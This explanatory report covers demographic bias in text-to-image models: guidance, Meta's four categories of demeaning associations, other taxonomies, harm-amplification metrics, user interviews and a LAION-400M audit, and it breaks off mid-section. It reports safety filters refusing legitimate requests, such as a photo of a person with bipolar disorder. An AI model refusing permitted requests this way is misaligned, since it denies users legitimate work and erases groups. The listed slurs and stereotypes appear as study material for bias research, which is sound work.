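# Problematic demographic associations in text-to-image generation: types, origins in social data, and mitigation by fine-tuning

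## How text-to-image models work and what a demographic association is

Text-to-image models are machine-learning systems that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. They reached a wide public in 2022, when DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out between April and August (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023, *Situating the social issues of image generation models*). Many of the pictures show people, and how those people appear follows patterns that users did not ask for. For example, a model may produce a man almost every time the prompt asks for a doctor. At Meta, the prompt "A woman with a hippopotamus" produced a hippopotamus with human features, one of several cases in *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation* (Epstein, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Researchers study where such links between groups of people and stereotyped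 or demeaning concepts come from, and what removing them involves, including any loss of image quality.

### One prompt, step by step

A diffusion model builds an image by removing noise in small steps, guided by a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". A text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Many systems use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to give higher scores to images and captions that belong together than to those that do not. (The same score is also used to filter training data and measure quality.) The numbers for "doctor" therefore depend on the pictures that appeared with that word online. If those pictures showed mostly men, a bias towards men enters before any image is generated. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) make this point in their survey of the field, *Operationalizing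 Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*.

Next the software generates random noise, similar to television static. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and expand it into pixels only at the end. Developers trained the network by adding known amounts of noise to real captioned images and having it predict the added noise. To make a new image, the network predicts the noise and the software subtracts part of it, and this step is repeated. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 such steps.

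They also trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the network's internal activity partway through. At step 6 it could already answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint. Its answers on texture, clothing, hair and colour improved a good deal in later steps. (A wrong early answer may only mean that the reader failed, so the timing is approximate.)

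Perceived gender, the label that a person or classifier assigns from appearance, also seems to settle early. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *Strike a POSE* that the layout was largely fixed within the first 10 to 20 percent of steps and that gender became recognizable at about the same time. When they used a prompt for a man in the opening steps and then switched to a prompt for a woman, three of the four models they tested produced a woman in only 50 to 81 percent of images.

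### Filling in the blanks

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" is under-specified, meaning that it leaves the doctor's group membership open. A photograph of a face usually shows such details, so the model has to supply an age, a skin tone and a perceived gender. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, proposed that systems consider two responses: reproduce the vagueness in the image, or return a varied set of images that covers the possible readings. Portraits are rarely vague in this way. In a test of three early systems, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) found in *A Friendly Face* that no more than 6 percent of any system's images were judged by even one of the three annotators to give no cue to gender.

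Most of the details a model fills in are harmless. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for any property that the prompt did not imply. In its example of "a doctor", both the white coat and the male figure count.

When a prompt doesn't specify gender, the model's choice of gender starts in the random noise. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5: cross-attention, which brings in the prompt, and self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another. "A photo of a person" contains no gender word for cross-attention to pass along. Zaleska and colleagues argue that self-attention instead combines chance cues, such as a hairstyle in one area and lipstick in another, into a consistent person. Their intervention supports this. On their measure, the original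 model's gender mix was 0.564 from the reference mix. Steering after the cross-attention layers reduced that distance to 0.365, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085.

Random noise alone does not explain a systematic skew, though. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for starting noise that would produce a chosen demographic from the prompt "photo of a doctor". The direct search often failed to converge, and even an improved version could fail, particularly for under-represented pairings of group and occupation. These failures would be expected if training had made doctors from some groups much easier to generate than doctors from others.

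### Guidance

Users want images that match the prompt closely, and almost every system gets this with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers blank out the caption for a fraction of the examples (20 percent in Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), *GLIDE*, which applied the technique to free-form text). The network thus learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation it does both, and the software combines the results:

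guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *w* × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

The number *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prediction for "a photo of a doctor" from the prediction without a prompt. Ho and Salimans, whose *w* is one lower than the one used here, showed that a larger value makes individual images more faithful but the whole set less varied. They also warned that this loss of variety could be harmful where some parts of the data are under-represented.

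To see why, suppose that how well an image matches the prompt depends only on the doctor's gender. Guidance then multiplies each group's share without the prompt by (share with the prompt ÷ share without it)^*w*, and rescales the results to add up to one. If women make up 50 percent of people without a prompt and 30 percent of doctors at *w* = 1, they fall to about 16 percent at *w* = 2 and 7 percent at *w* = 3. Real images also vary within each group, so real models do not follow these numbers, but the drift does occur. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured it by comparing low and high scales across 25 occupations and four prompt templates. In the model FLUX.2, a higher scale strengthened the majority gender in 96.2 percent of cases for occupations that men dominate in the US workforce, and in 39.6 percent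 for those that women dominate.

The asymmetry follows from the subtraction in the formula, which moves the gender mix away from that of the model's unconditional predictions. Kim and colleagues infer that FLUX.2's unconditional predictions lean female, so an occupation that comes out 55 percent female at a low guidance scale can drift towards men as the scale rises. When they shifted the blank prompt towards "male", the asymmetry shrank.

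### Where a developer can step in

Developers can change the images a model produces for the prompt "a photo of a doctor" at several points, beginning with the training data. Web-scale collections take their captions from the text that websites attach to images, and automatic filters discard some of the pairs. The next stage is pretraining, the long first round of learning. It usually trains the model to produce output that resembles the image that originally accompanied the caption, and Katirai and colleagues note that optimizing for image quality alone tends to leave fairness out. Repeating this stage takes a lot of computation; version 1.1 of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of GPU time.

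Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples or with a new objective, and takes less compute than the original training. Training on new examples makes the model's outputs look more like them. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned on images that human reviewers had screened twice. In preference tuning, a reward model scores each image, often by predicting which image people would prefer, and training pushes the generator towards images with high scores, and so towards any bias in the scoring.

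The remaining options do not change the model's weights. Prompt rewriting adds words before the text encoder runs, turning "doctor" into "female doctor" in some requests. Smith and colleagues consider this a superficial fix because the model is still skewed without it. Output filtering blocks finished images that break a rule.

### What counts as a problematic association

Epstein and colleagues define a problematic association as an explicit or implicit link between a group of people and a concept, where the link reflects a long-standing negative narrative about the group. They sort these links into four categories. A link is explicit if it appears in the person's body, such as a woman with an animal's ears, and implicit if it appears in the background, pose or props. The definition draws on the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who argued in 1958 that race prejudice has less to do with private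 feelings than with where people place their own group relative to others.

This makes the test partly historical. Doctors are also associated with white coats, but that association harms nobody. A picture of a person beside an animal can be pleasant when it shows one person and repeat an old insult when it shows another. Telling the two pictures apart requires someone who knows the insult, because counting pixels or faces won't reveal it. Epstein and colleagues consulted subject-matter experts for this reason, and Meta held roundtables with academics.

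Associations can also run from concept to group or from group to concept, and an audit of one direction can miss the other. In the first, the prompt gives a role or trait and the model chooses which people to depict. Fraser and colleagues tested this direction with prompts such as "portrait of a poor person". All three systems they tested tended to produce darker-skinned men for "poor", although the systems disagreed on many other traits. In the second, the prompt names a group and the model adds details the prompt didn't mention, such as poverty or danger.

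Chakraborty and colleagues tested the group-to-concept direction by prompting four models for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, with the same starting noise. The models tended to show the men working and the women posing for the camera. The women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation. Counting the men and women in the images would not have revealed these differences, because each model nearly always drew the gender in the prompt.

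The two directions also differ numerically. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images of people, 50 contain some sign of danger, 20 show members of a small minority, and 10 do both. The minority appears in 20 percent of the images with signs of danger, against 2 percent overall. Signs of danger appear in 50 percent of the minority's images, against 5 percent overall. Both rates are ten times the overall rate, but an auditor who prompts for "a dangerous person" would see the minority in one picture out of five, while a user who names the minority would see signs of danger in one out of two.

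Under-representation is a different problem. Smith and colleagues distinguish representation bias, where outputs favour some groups over others, from stereotyping bias, where a group appears with roles, settings or visual cues that the prompt didn't specify. A model can rarely show a group but depict it in ordinary ways, or show it often but in demeaning ways. In the second case, showing the group more often without changing the association only produces more demeaning images.

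### Why a word filter fails

Many systems screen prompts against a list of forbidden terms. This works for slurs but not for "a woman with a whale", in which every word is harmless. Blocking "woman" would be absurd, and blocking "whale" would stop a marine biologist from illustrating a lecture. Blocking the two words together is narrower but still refuses a legitimate request for an image of a woman and, separately, a whale. Epstein and colleagues contrast this prompt with "a woman as a whale", where the user does ask for the insult. With "a woman with a whale", the fault arises during generation, so the same prompt can produce a good image from one sample of random noise and a conflation, in which the person and animal are merged, from another.

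The prompt "a photo of a doctor" gives a filter even less to detect because it names no group. A filter that reacts to group names can also do harm by blocking requests and so removing the group from view altogether. Smith and colleagues cite a user who asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder and received a notice that the request might violate the content policy.

### Harm without a decision

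Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans, unequally. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, or whether it portrays the group at all. A demeaning picture falls into this second category because it does not in itself deny anyone a job or a loan. *Back to the Communities* (2025) also lists quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some users. Earlier research concentrated on allocative harm because, according to *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), until recently most high-stakes systems made predictions that governed access to things like housing, credit and insurance. Systems that produce pictures and text for a mass audience have made representational harm a larger concern.

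*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does, such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group, from the effect this has on people. The distinction was developed for language systems but can also be applied to images. An audit of outputs shows only what the system does, so evidence of the effect has to come from studies of viewers. Smith and colleagues point to experiments in which skewed images changed what people believed about the real make-up of groups. One association can also cause more than one kind of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a system that ties leadership to men, which keeps women out of view as leaders and can also feed into unfair hiring.

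### What the usual quality measures miss

Anyone who corrects an association also has to show that the images are still good. One of the three most common measures for this is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes a large batch of generated images and a batch of real ones through a separate network and compares the overall statistics of the resulting features. A lower score is better. If the real batch contains mostly male doctors, a model gets a better FID by drawing mostly male doctors, so Kim and colleagues adjusted the groups in their reference set to match their target mix.

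The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. A male doctor and a female doctor both fit "a photo of a doctor", so the score doesn't detect when a model generates only one of them.

Human preference is the most direct of the three because people look at two images and pick one, sometimes judging separate qualities. Judges in the study by Nichol and colleagues preferred GLIDE to the original DALL-E 87 percent of the time for realism and 69 percent for fit with the caption. A judge who sees one pair at a time can't notice demographic patterns across many images, such as a hundred doctors who are all men.

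These measures barely changed when Kim and colleagues improved gender balance in Stable Diffusion 3. Their correction to guidance reduced the worst deviation from an even gender split, averaged over 33 occupations, from 43.0 to 36.6 percentage points. The CLIP score rose from 27.36 to 27.38, and PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, fell from 20.29 to 20.23.

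## Meta's four categories of problematic association

Reviewers need a description of the kinds of images that demean people, because quality scores do not identify them. Epstein and colleagues wrote one in February 2024 for their work on image models at Meta. They sorted problematic associations into four categories and took many of their examples from scholars who had documented the insult or stereotype.

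### The categories and their examples

Category 1 covers people conflated with animals or mythological creatures. One long-standing example is simianization, the depiction of Black people as monkeys or other primates. Other examples depict Jewish people as rats or the devil, Muslims as snakes, and women as whales or hippopotamuses. Epstein and colleagues also include the depiction of Native Americans as "savages", though a savage is neither an animal nor a mythological creature. A good response to the prompt "a woman with a whale" shows the woman and the whale as separate beings.

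Category 2 covers people conflated with food or objects, such as gay men with fruit and disabled people with vegetables. Epstein and colleagues trace the vegetable insult to an 1866 report from Guy's Hospital in London about a man who lay in a "vegetative state" for 15 months. George Bernard Shaw had a character use "old vegetable" as an insult in a play he wrote around 1920, and "persistent vegetative state" became a formal diagnosis in 1972. A good output shows the person holding or eating the food, with none of the food's features on the person's body.

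Category 3 links a group to a negative concept. Some of these links villainize the group, as when Black people are associated with crime, Latinos with drug dealing, or Muslims with terrorism. Others marginalize the group by showing it as lazy, dirty, sick, few in number or irrelevant, or by showing its members in low-wage jobs as janitors and house cleaners. The category also includes white people with necks red from sunburn, an allusion to the American insult "redneck".

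Category 4 covers associations that portray a group as distant from the norm. Most are forms of othering, which means treating people as fundamentally unlike oneself. A model might make members of a group look odd, unpredictable, overly emotional, in need of charity or even from outer space. It might also make them look especially athletic, hard-working or perfect. Epstein and colleagues give the examples of portraying Asians as perfect and Jewish people as geniuses. The rest of the category is misidentification, such as linking immigrants with illegal status or giving a transgender person the wrong gender.

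Annotators can spot an explicit link, such as a snout or a tail, fairly easily. An implicit link takes more interpretation, for example when a woman with an entirely human body crouches on all fours beside a hippopotamus. That image would pass both of the sample questions that Epstein and colleagues print for their annotators, which ask whether everything in the prompt is present and whether human and animal features have merged.

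Automated checks also struggle with context. In *TIDIER*, Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) stored 31 stereotypes as triples of subject, predicate and object, seven written by hand and 24 extracted from collections of hate speech. Their software rewrites prompts that contain these combinations and leaves others, such as "a Muslim architect", unchanged. This is an improvement on a list of banned words. But in one of their examples, the software changes "a Muslim near explosives" to "a Muslim person walking through an airport", a setting that many viewers connect with the same stereotype.

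### Position rather than hostility

Epstein and colleagues based their idea of prejudice on a 1958 essay by Herbert Blumer, who argued that race prejudice "exists basically in a sense of group position", a shared idea of where one's own group belongs in relation to another. Most researchers at the time instead treated it as feelings inside individuals, such as hatred or intolerance, and looked for its causes in temperament, personality or experience.

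The essay, also available in Portuguese as *Preconceito de raça como sentido de posição de grupo* (Blumer, 2013), describes four feelings in a dominant group. Its members feel superior, see the other group as alien, feel entitled to certain jobs, property, offices and prestige, and fear that the other group wants a share. Blumer held that the first two feelings can produce aversion but do not amount to prejudice. Adding entitlement is not enough either, because all three occur in feudal and caste societies where everyone accepts the ranking. Prejudice also requires the fear that the lower group is leaving its place.

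This theory helps explain how "needing charity" can belong on the same list as "crazy". Blumer observed that members of a dominant group may feel hatred, pity or even kindness towards the group below them and still agree about where it belongs, so a picture can repeat the ranking without being hostile. Epstein and colleagues do not match their entries to Blumer's four feelings, but several correspond closely. "Lazy" expresses superiority, "unrelatable" expresses strangeness, the janitor fits a belief that better jobs belong to someone else, and the terrorist fits a sense of threat.

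Blumer also thought that people form their image of another group mainly from what they hear in public, in speeches, the press and stories, and much less from daily contact with individuals. This is a reason to worry about a system that produces pictures for millions of users, but it is not a measurement of the pictures' effect. Blumer thought speakers with prestige and authority had the most influence, and generated images don't come from such speakers.

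Blumer confined the four feelings to dominant racial groups, whereas Epstein and colleagues apply the idea to women, disabled people and many others. Bobo (1999) argued in *Prejudice as Group Position* that the theory could also describe how a subordinate group sees a dominant one, and how minorities see each other. The sunburnt white neck example needs an extension like this. Bobo also noted that earlier studies had tested Blumer's mechanism only indirectly or with poor measures, so Blumer's essay is better support for including an entry in the taxonomy than for predicting how an image will affect its viewers.

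### Choosing the groups

Epstein and colleagues suggest starting from civil rights and human rights law when deciding which groups to consider. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Later laws added age, disability and pregnancy, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held in *Bostock* that Title VII also covers sexual orientation and gender identity. Some states also protect veteran status, immigration status or source of income, among other characteristics.

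The expert consultations and roundtables helped identify insults against groups, because the law only names the groups. Epstein and colleagues strongly recommend that others hold them too, because members of a group can confirm whether an association matters to them. They do not report how many people took part or where the participants disagreed.

They also want developers to include groups with no documented negative narrative, since new narratives can develop. This is prudent but conflicts with their definition, which requires a long-standing narrative. One of their three test cases pairs a sheep with an aromantic person (someone who feels little or no romantic attraction). "Sheep" is an insult for anyone weak, cowardly or easily led, and Epstein and colleagues cite no history of its use against aromantic people in particular. A hybrid of person and sheep is a bad image either way, but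 this case tests for conflation more than for a demeaning narrative about a group.

### Five images to classify

The five images below are invented, but two are based on user reports. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with university students in India, Ghana and Nigeria who looked for failures in image models. Participants reported that models associated Kashmiris with violence and filled everyday local scenes with dirt and poverty.

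| Prompt | Image | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A woman with a whale" | A woman with grey whale skin and a blowhole | 1, explicit |
| "A gay man at breakfast" | An ordinary man, with fruit on his shirt, the wallpaper and the table | 2, implicit |
| "A man from Kashmir" | A man holding a rifle in a ruined street | 3, villainizing |
| "An Asian student" | A flawless teenager surrounded by trophies | 4, othering |
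| "A family at home in Ghana" | People in filthy clothes accepting a food parcel | 3 and 4 |

The whale and rifle examples are easy to judge, but the breakfast example is harder because fruit is a common breakfast food. An auditor would also have to run "a man at breakfast", ideally from the same starting noise, and see whether the fruit disappears. If it stays, the word "gay" didn't cause it.

The student is the flattering stereotype. The picture goes into category 4 because Epstein and colleagues include "too perfect" among the ways of setting a group apart, even though nothing in it is unpleasant and many real teenagers have trophies.

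In the Ghanaian scene, filthy clothes fall under "dirty" in category 3 and the food parcel under "needing charity" in category 4. Epstein and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them. An annotator could record both, but the category totals would then exceed the number of images. A team that allowed only one label per image would get different totals from the same images.

### Problems with the boundaries

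The categories also overlap in their wording. Category 3 includes "sick" and "deviant behavior", and category 4 includes "unhealthy" and "odd behaviors". Two careful annotators could easily put the same image of a hospital bed in different categories.

The usual way to find out is to give several people the same images and correct their agreement for chance. With two annotators, Cohen's kappa does this:

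κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 70 percent of images and would agree on 40 percent by chance, κ is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. Epstein and colleagues don't report κ for the four categories or for the simpler question of whether an image contains a problematic association at all. Several people reviewed each image and the majority decided, so a two-to-one vote would count the same as a unanimous one. Epstein and colleagues say that training annotators beforehand makes ratings more reliable, but they give no numbers.

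The line between categories 1 and 2 has a different origin. Epstein and colleagues separate animals from food and objects because conflation with food is easier to correct. An animal has eyes and a mouth that can come out looking human, while a carrot can appear without any human-like features. This distinction helps engineers plan their work, but it doesn't measure how much an image hurts. Calling a disabled person a vegetable denies that the person has a mind, and calling a Black person an ape denies that the person is fully human. Both are dehumanizing, and readers should not take the numbering as a scale of severity.

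Praise is hard to fit into the definition of a problematic association, which requires a negative narrative, because "genius" is not negative on its face. The best argument for including it is that such praise still marks a group as different, and that Blumer's dominant group may see a talented rival as a threat. This argument applies to a pattern, such as a model giving trophies to every Asian student and to few others, but hardly at all to a single picture of an Asian student with trophies.

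None of the four categories covers such patterns. Tests of Sora, OpenAI's video model, found another example. WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) drew on a review of hundreds of generated videos, and according to Futurism, every video for "a disabled person" showed someone in a wheelchair who stayed in place. Any one of these clips could be a fair portrait of somebody, so the fault is visible only when the clips are viewed together. Epstein and colleagues do list "few in number" as a marginalizing description, but that concerns what a picture conveys about a group, not how often the group appears. They call skewed distributions extremely important but chose to work on a different problem.

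### Groups and harms outside the American list

Epstein and colleagues restricted their research to groups in the United States but expected the categories to apply elsewhere with additional groups, and they do so fairly well. The American laws they cite don't include caste, yet a caste insult can fit category 1 exactly. Christopher (2025), in *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, reported pervasive caste prejudice in OpenAI's models, including against Dalits, the people whom the caste system places at the bottom. *Why AI Caste bias is more Dangerous than you think* relays the investigation's finding that three of Sora's first ten images for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals, among them a dalmatian with its tongue out. The dalmatian may have appeared only because the words have similar spellings, but a Dalit user would still see a dog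 in response to the prompt.

A longer list of groups helps with cases like this. *ViSAGe* (2024) covers 135 identity groups worldwide and has annotators mark which stereotypes are visible in each group's images. It then compares the likelihood of a stereotypical attribute appearing with that of a randomly chosen, non-stereotypical one. If the stereotypical attribute appeared in 60 percent of a group's images and the random one in 20 percent, the ratio would be three. This ratio also measures patterns across many images, which Meta's categories do not.

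Other failures would not fit the categories no matter how many groups were listed. Rastogi and colleagues analysed comments from participants in India and Ghana who had chosen "Other" because none of the harm types on the form suited what they saw. (The students from Nigeria had left too few comments to include.) Participants complained most often that models could not draw things of cultural importance. For example, the prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", which refers to a people of Ghana and Togo, produced a white man operating on a sheep. Category 4, misidentification, comes closest because the surgeon has the wrong ethnicity, but it does not quite describe a picture with no Ewe people in it.

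*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* distinguishes two ways a system can fail to represent a group. It can leave the group out, or it can show the group with the symbols of another, usually dominant, culture. Over time, the second takes away the group's power to define itself. Corvi and colleagues treat erasure as a harm alongside stereotyping and demeaning, with definitions meant to support valid measurement. Rastogi and colleagues used these three categories to sort many of their participants' complaints. Meta's categories cover stereotyping and demeaning in detail but include none for erasure.

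Some complaints were about violations of social norms rather than the portrayal of a group. In Ghana, one participant objected to an image of a man waving with his left hand, which is rude there, and another objected to an image of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo. Rastogi and colleagues call this normative dissonance and leave open how a model should handle it. A developer could reasonably decide that some of these images are acceptable, since fishermen do sometimes break taboos.

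### Six types of bias

The April 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues uses "bias" for an observed disparity and "fairness" for a comparison with a stated ideal, so an auditor can report bias without first deciding that anyone has been insulted. Two of the survey's six types, representation and stereotyping, concern who appears in images and which unrequested traits they are given.

- Amplification bias is a shift away from the proportions in the training data. In the survey's example, women make up about 25 percent of engineers in the training set and about 10 percent in the output.
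- Composition bias puts people into the wrong roles in a scene. The prompt "boy feeding woman" tends to produce a woman feeding a boy.
- Censorship bias arises when safety filters suppress or alter content for certain identities, as in the refused request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder.
- Fidelity bias means that a model makes more errors for some groups than for others, such as white torsos with Black limbs.

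These types cover several problems that Meta's scheme omits. The video model's wheelchairs are stereotyping bias, and an all-male set of doctors is representation bias. The reversed feeding scene contains no insult, so it falls outside Meta's categories, but the user still cannot get an image that departs from the expected roles. A team that removes demeaning images by blocking requests could also report success under Meta's categories, even though the blocked group no longer appears in the model's images.

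The survey accounts less well for the history behind an image. It would count a hybrid of a woman and a hippopotamus as fidelity bias if the error occurred more often with women than with men. If the error occurred equally often with both, the disparity would be zero, even though only the woman's picture repeats an established insult about her body. The same applies to hybrids of Black people and apes. A reviewer needs Meta's list, or something like it, to distinguish errors that repeat such insults from those that don't.

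### When the image is worse than the prompt

*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google, 2024) proposes comparing how harmful an image is with how harmful its prompt was, which neither scheme does. It defines harm amplification as occurring when the output is more harmful than the prompt. In its example, a request for "people at a party" returns women dancing in bikinis. The prompt and the image might each pass a safety check, but together they show that the model sexualized women without being asked to.

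Harm amplification compares a model's output with the user's prompt, and it need not involve a demographic group. It is easy to confuse with amplification bias, which compares output with training data. If the prompt were "a woman with a whale" and the model produced a hybrid of the two, that would be harm amplification. The same image would count less, or not at all, if the prompt were "a woman as a whale", because the user had already asked for the insult.

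Hao and colleagues tested three ways of measuring harm amplification. Two of them use separate classifiers to score the prompt and the image for harm from 0 to 1. The simpler of these two divides both scales into equal bands and counts an image as amplifying harm if it falls into a higher band than its prompt. With ten bands, a prompt at 0.15 is in the second band and an image at 0.45 is in the fifth, so the image counts as amplifying harm.

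The second method avoids comparing two scales that may not match. Hao and colleagues generated almost two million images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from about 497,000 prompts and grouped the prompts into five bands by harm score. For each band they took the mean image score plus two standard deviations, then fitted a straight line through the five values to get the thresholds. An image above the threshold is unusually harmful for prompts in its band. If a model sexualizes women in most images for harmless prompts, the mean therefore rises, the threshold rises with it, and typical images fall below the threshold. Hao and colleagues warn that a skewed dataset will bias the thresholds.

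The third method is for people without such classifiers. It uses CLIP to compare the prompt and the image with a list of harm words *h*, such as "nude" or "blood":

*D* = average over all *h* of [similarity(*h*, image) − similarity(*h*, prompt)]

A large *D* means that the image lies closer to the harm words than the prompt does.

Hao and colleagues tested the methods on 1,125 prompt-image pairs from a public contest for finding failures in image models. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately, and a pair counted as amplification if a larger share of raters found the image harmful than found the prompt harmful. For sexual content, the band method was correct in 91 percent of the cases it flagged, and it found 95 percent of the true cases. For violence, the figures were 71 and 55 percent. The CLIP method was correct in only 32 percent of the cases it flagged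 for violence.

In the same pairs, images of perceived women had significantly higher rates of sexual amplification than images of perceived men, but the difference for violence was not significant. The contest invited people to provoke failures, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The result still reveals a gap in Meta's list, which Epstein and colleagues fill with dozens of negative concepts and ways of othering but not sexualization. A reviewer could classify it as a negative concept in category 3, but would have no reason from the list to look for it.

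Google's measurements have the opposite limitation. Hao and colleagues tested only for sexual and violent content, and a classifier for either would probably give a low score to an image of a fully clothed woman with hippopotamus ears. Their definition covers that image, but measuring such cases would require a classifier for dehumanization and a list of insults to train it on.

### What users named

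The three schemes so far come from researchers, but Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, asked people who use these systems. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 133 crowdworkers then ranked images for "a front-facing photo of a person" by how well they matched expectations. The images most typical of the model's output often didn't match what people expected to see. The image that most often reached the top two rows was only 40th of 50 in similarity to the rest of the set, while the third most similar image appeared in 74 rankings and landed in the bottom two rows in 55 of them.

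Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 14 users about images of their own gender and nationality, and sorted their answers into erasure, stereotyping, disparagement and dehumanization. The answers included several forms of erasure. A British woman expected a roughly even split between men and women for "person from the UK" and saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he could identify with in the images of Canadians. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh thought the images of Bangladeshi women were fairly accurate, but none of the 50 showed her own community.

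That last complaint can arise even when no image is false or insulting. An Indian man from a city similarly said that rural pictures made sense for a mostly rural country, but that he had still hoped for one or two images of people like him. Matching national statistics might not satisfy the woman from Bangladesh either, because a very small community could be missing from 50 images by chance.

Non-binary participants objected that images of "a person of nonbinary gender" looked like slightly altered women, which one participant called "women-lite". Ghosh and colleagues checked this by computing image similarity. The non-binary images scored between 0.64 and 0.78 against images of women, and between 0.38 and 0.46 against images of men. Meta's category 4 covers this complaint because it includes the misidentification of non-binary people.

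Similarity scores gave less support to another complaint. A Venezuelan participant said that the women in her set all had the same nose, and Ghosh and colleagues thought the scores within the set, 0.62 to 0.79, confirmed this. But the set for "person" had scores of 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the Venezuelan women were slightly more varied. She may still be right about the noses, because a single score for the whole image could miss them. With 14 participants, and at most two from any country, the interviews can identify kinds of harm but not how common they are.

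Her set of 50 images also contained eight black squares, which Stable Diffusion displays when its filter flags an image as too sexual or otherwise unsafe. She was too angry to speak for the first few minutes of the task, and said that some of the visible women were undressed or flirting with the camera. Ghosh and colleagues classify this as dehumanization, a word that Epstein and colleagues use mainly for people turned into animals or things. The squares are censorship bias and the poses are stereotyping bias in the survey's terms. The poses are also harm amplification under Google's definition, since the prompt specified only a front-facing photo of a woman from Venezuela. A reviewer following Meta's annotation questions would pass every image except the black squares, because each of the others shows one woman with no animal features and nothing missing.

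## LAION-400M: how associations pass from web data to models

Stable Diffusion, which produced those images of Venezuelan women, learned from captioned pictures that LAION, a German non-profit, collected from the web. LAION took image addresses and the alt-text that websites attach to describe the images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the pairs with a high enough CLIP score. Its first large collection, LAION-400M, came out in 2021 with about 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B followed in 2022 with more than five billion. Both are open, so researchers can check whether an association in a model's images was already in the data.

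LAION-400M has no labels for the people in its images, and earlier audits relied on captions or small samples. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the whole dataset and compared those labels with what models produce.

### Labelling 200 million people

LAION distributes web addresses rather than images, and addresses stop working over time. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that contained about 376 million pairs, roughly nine-tenths of the original. They ran the YOLO11 object detector, which drew 277 million boxes around people. One annotator checked 200 images and found the detections correct in 82.5 percent. In 10 percent the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5 percent it had missed someone. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because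 automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

The team could not label that many boxes by hand, so it trained two classifiers. For the gender classifier, three vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures) first sorted a sample of three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team selected 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and trained the classifier on most of them. It gave the expected label for 97.2 percent of the boxes held back for testing, and was 95 and 90 percent accurate on two other datasets with gender labels.

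Race and ethnicity were harder to label. The team used seven groups and searched the captions for words related to each, including words for related countries. The three models then labelled a million images per group, and an image entered the training set only if all three labels matched the group that the search word suggested. The resulting classifier was right on 87.4 percent of held-back images, but the three models had already agreed on those images.

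The more demanding test compared the classifier with two human annotators on 648 images. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a human and was 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Perceived race is partly a matter of opinion, since even the two humans achieved only about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. Disagreement was high for the White, Latino and Middle Eastern groups, so figures for those groups are less certain than the size of the dataset might suggest.

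According to these labels, 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. White people account for about 28 percent, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked more than half of the boxes as unclear for race.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, June 2026) found a similar mix in the larger collection. The audit sampled about a million image addresses, retrieved 464,161 images and analysed 79,902 faces with two existing classifiers. Both classifiers put the White share at 50 to 60 percent and found people aged 20 to 39 overrepresented. One put the male share at 57 to 61 percent and the other at more than 70 percent. The sampling error was at most about half a percentage point, so the choice of classifier affected the results far more than the sample size did.

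In both classifiers' results, women were also over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar age gap in generated images.

### Crime words

To look for demeaning links, Girrbach and colleagues drew up a list of 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest". They collected every image with one of these words in its caption, set aside images with unclear or mixed labels, and compared each group's share with its share in the dataset as a whole:

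relative change = (share among images with crime words ÷ share among all images) − 1

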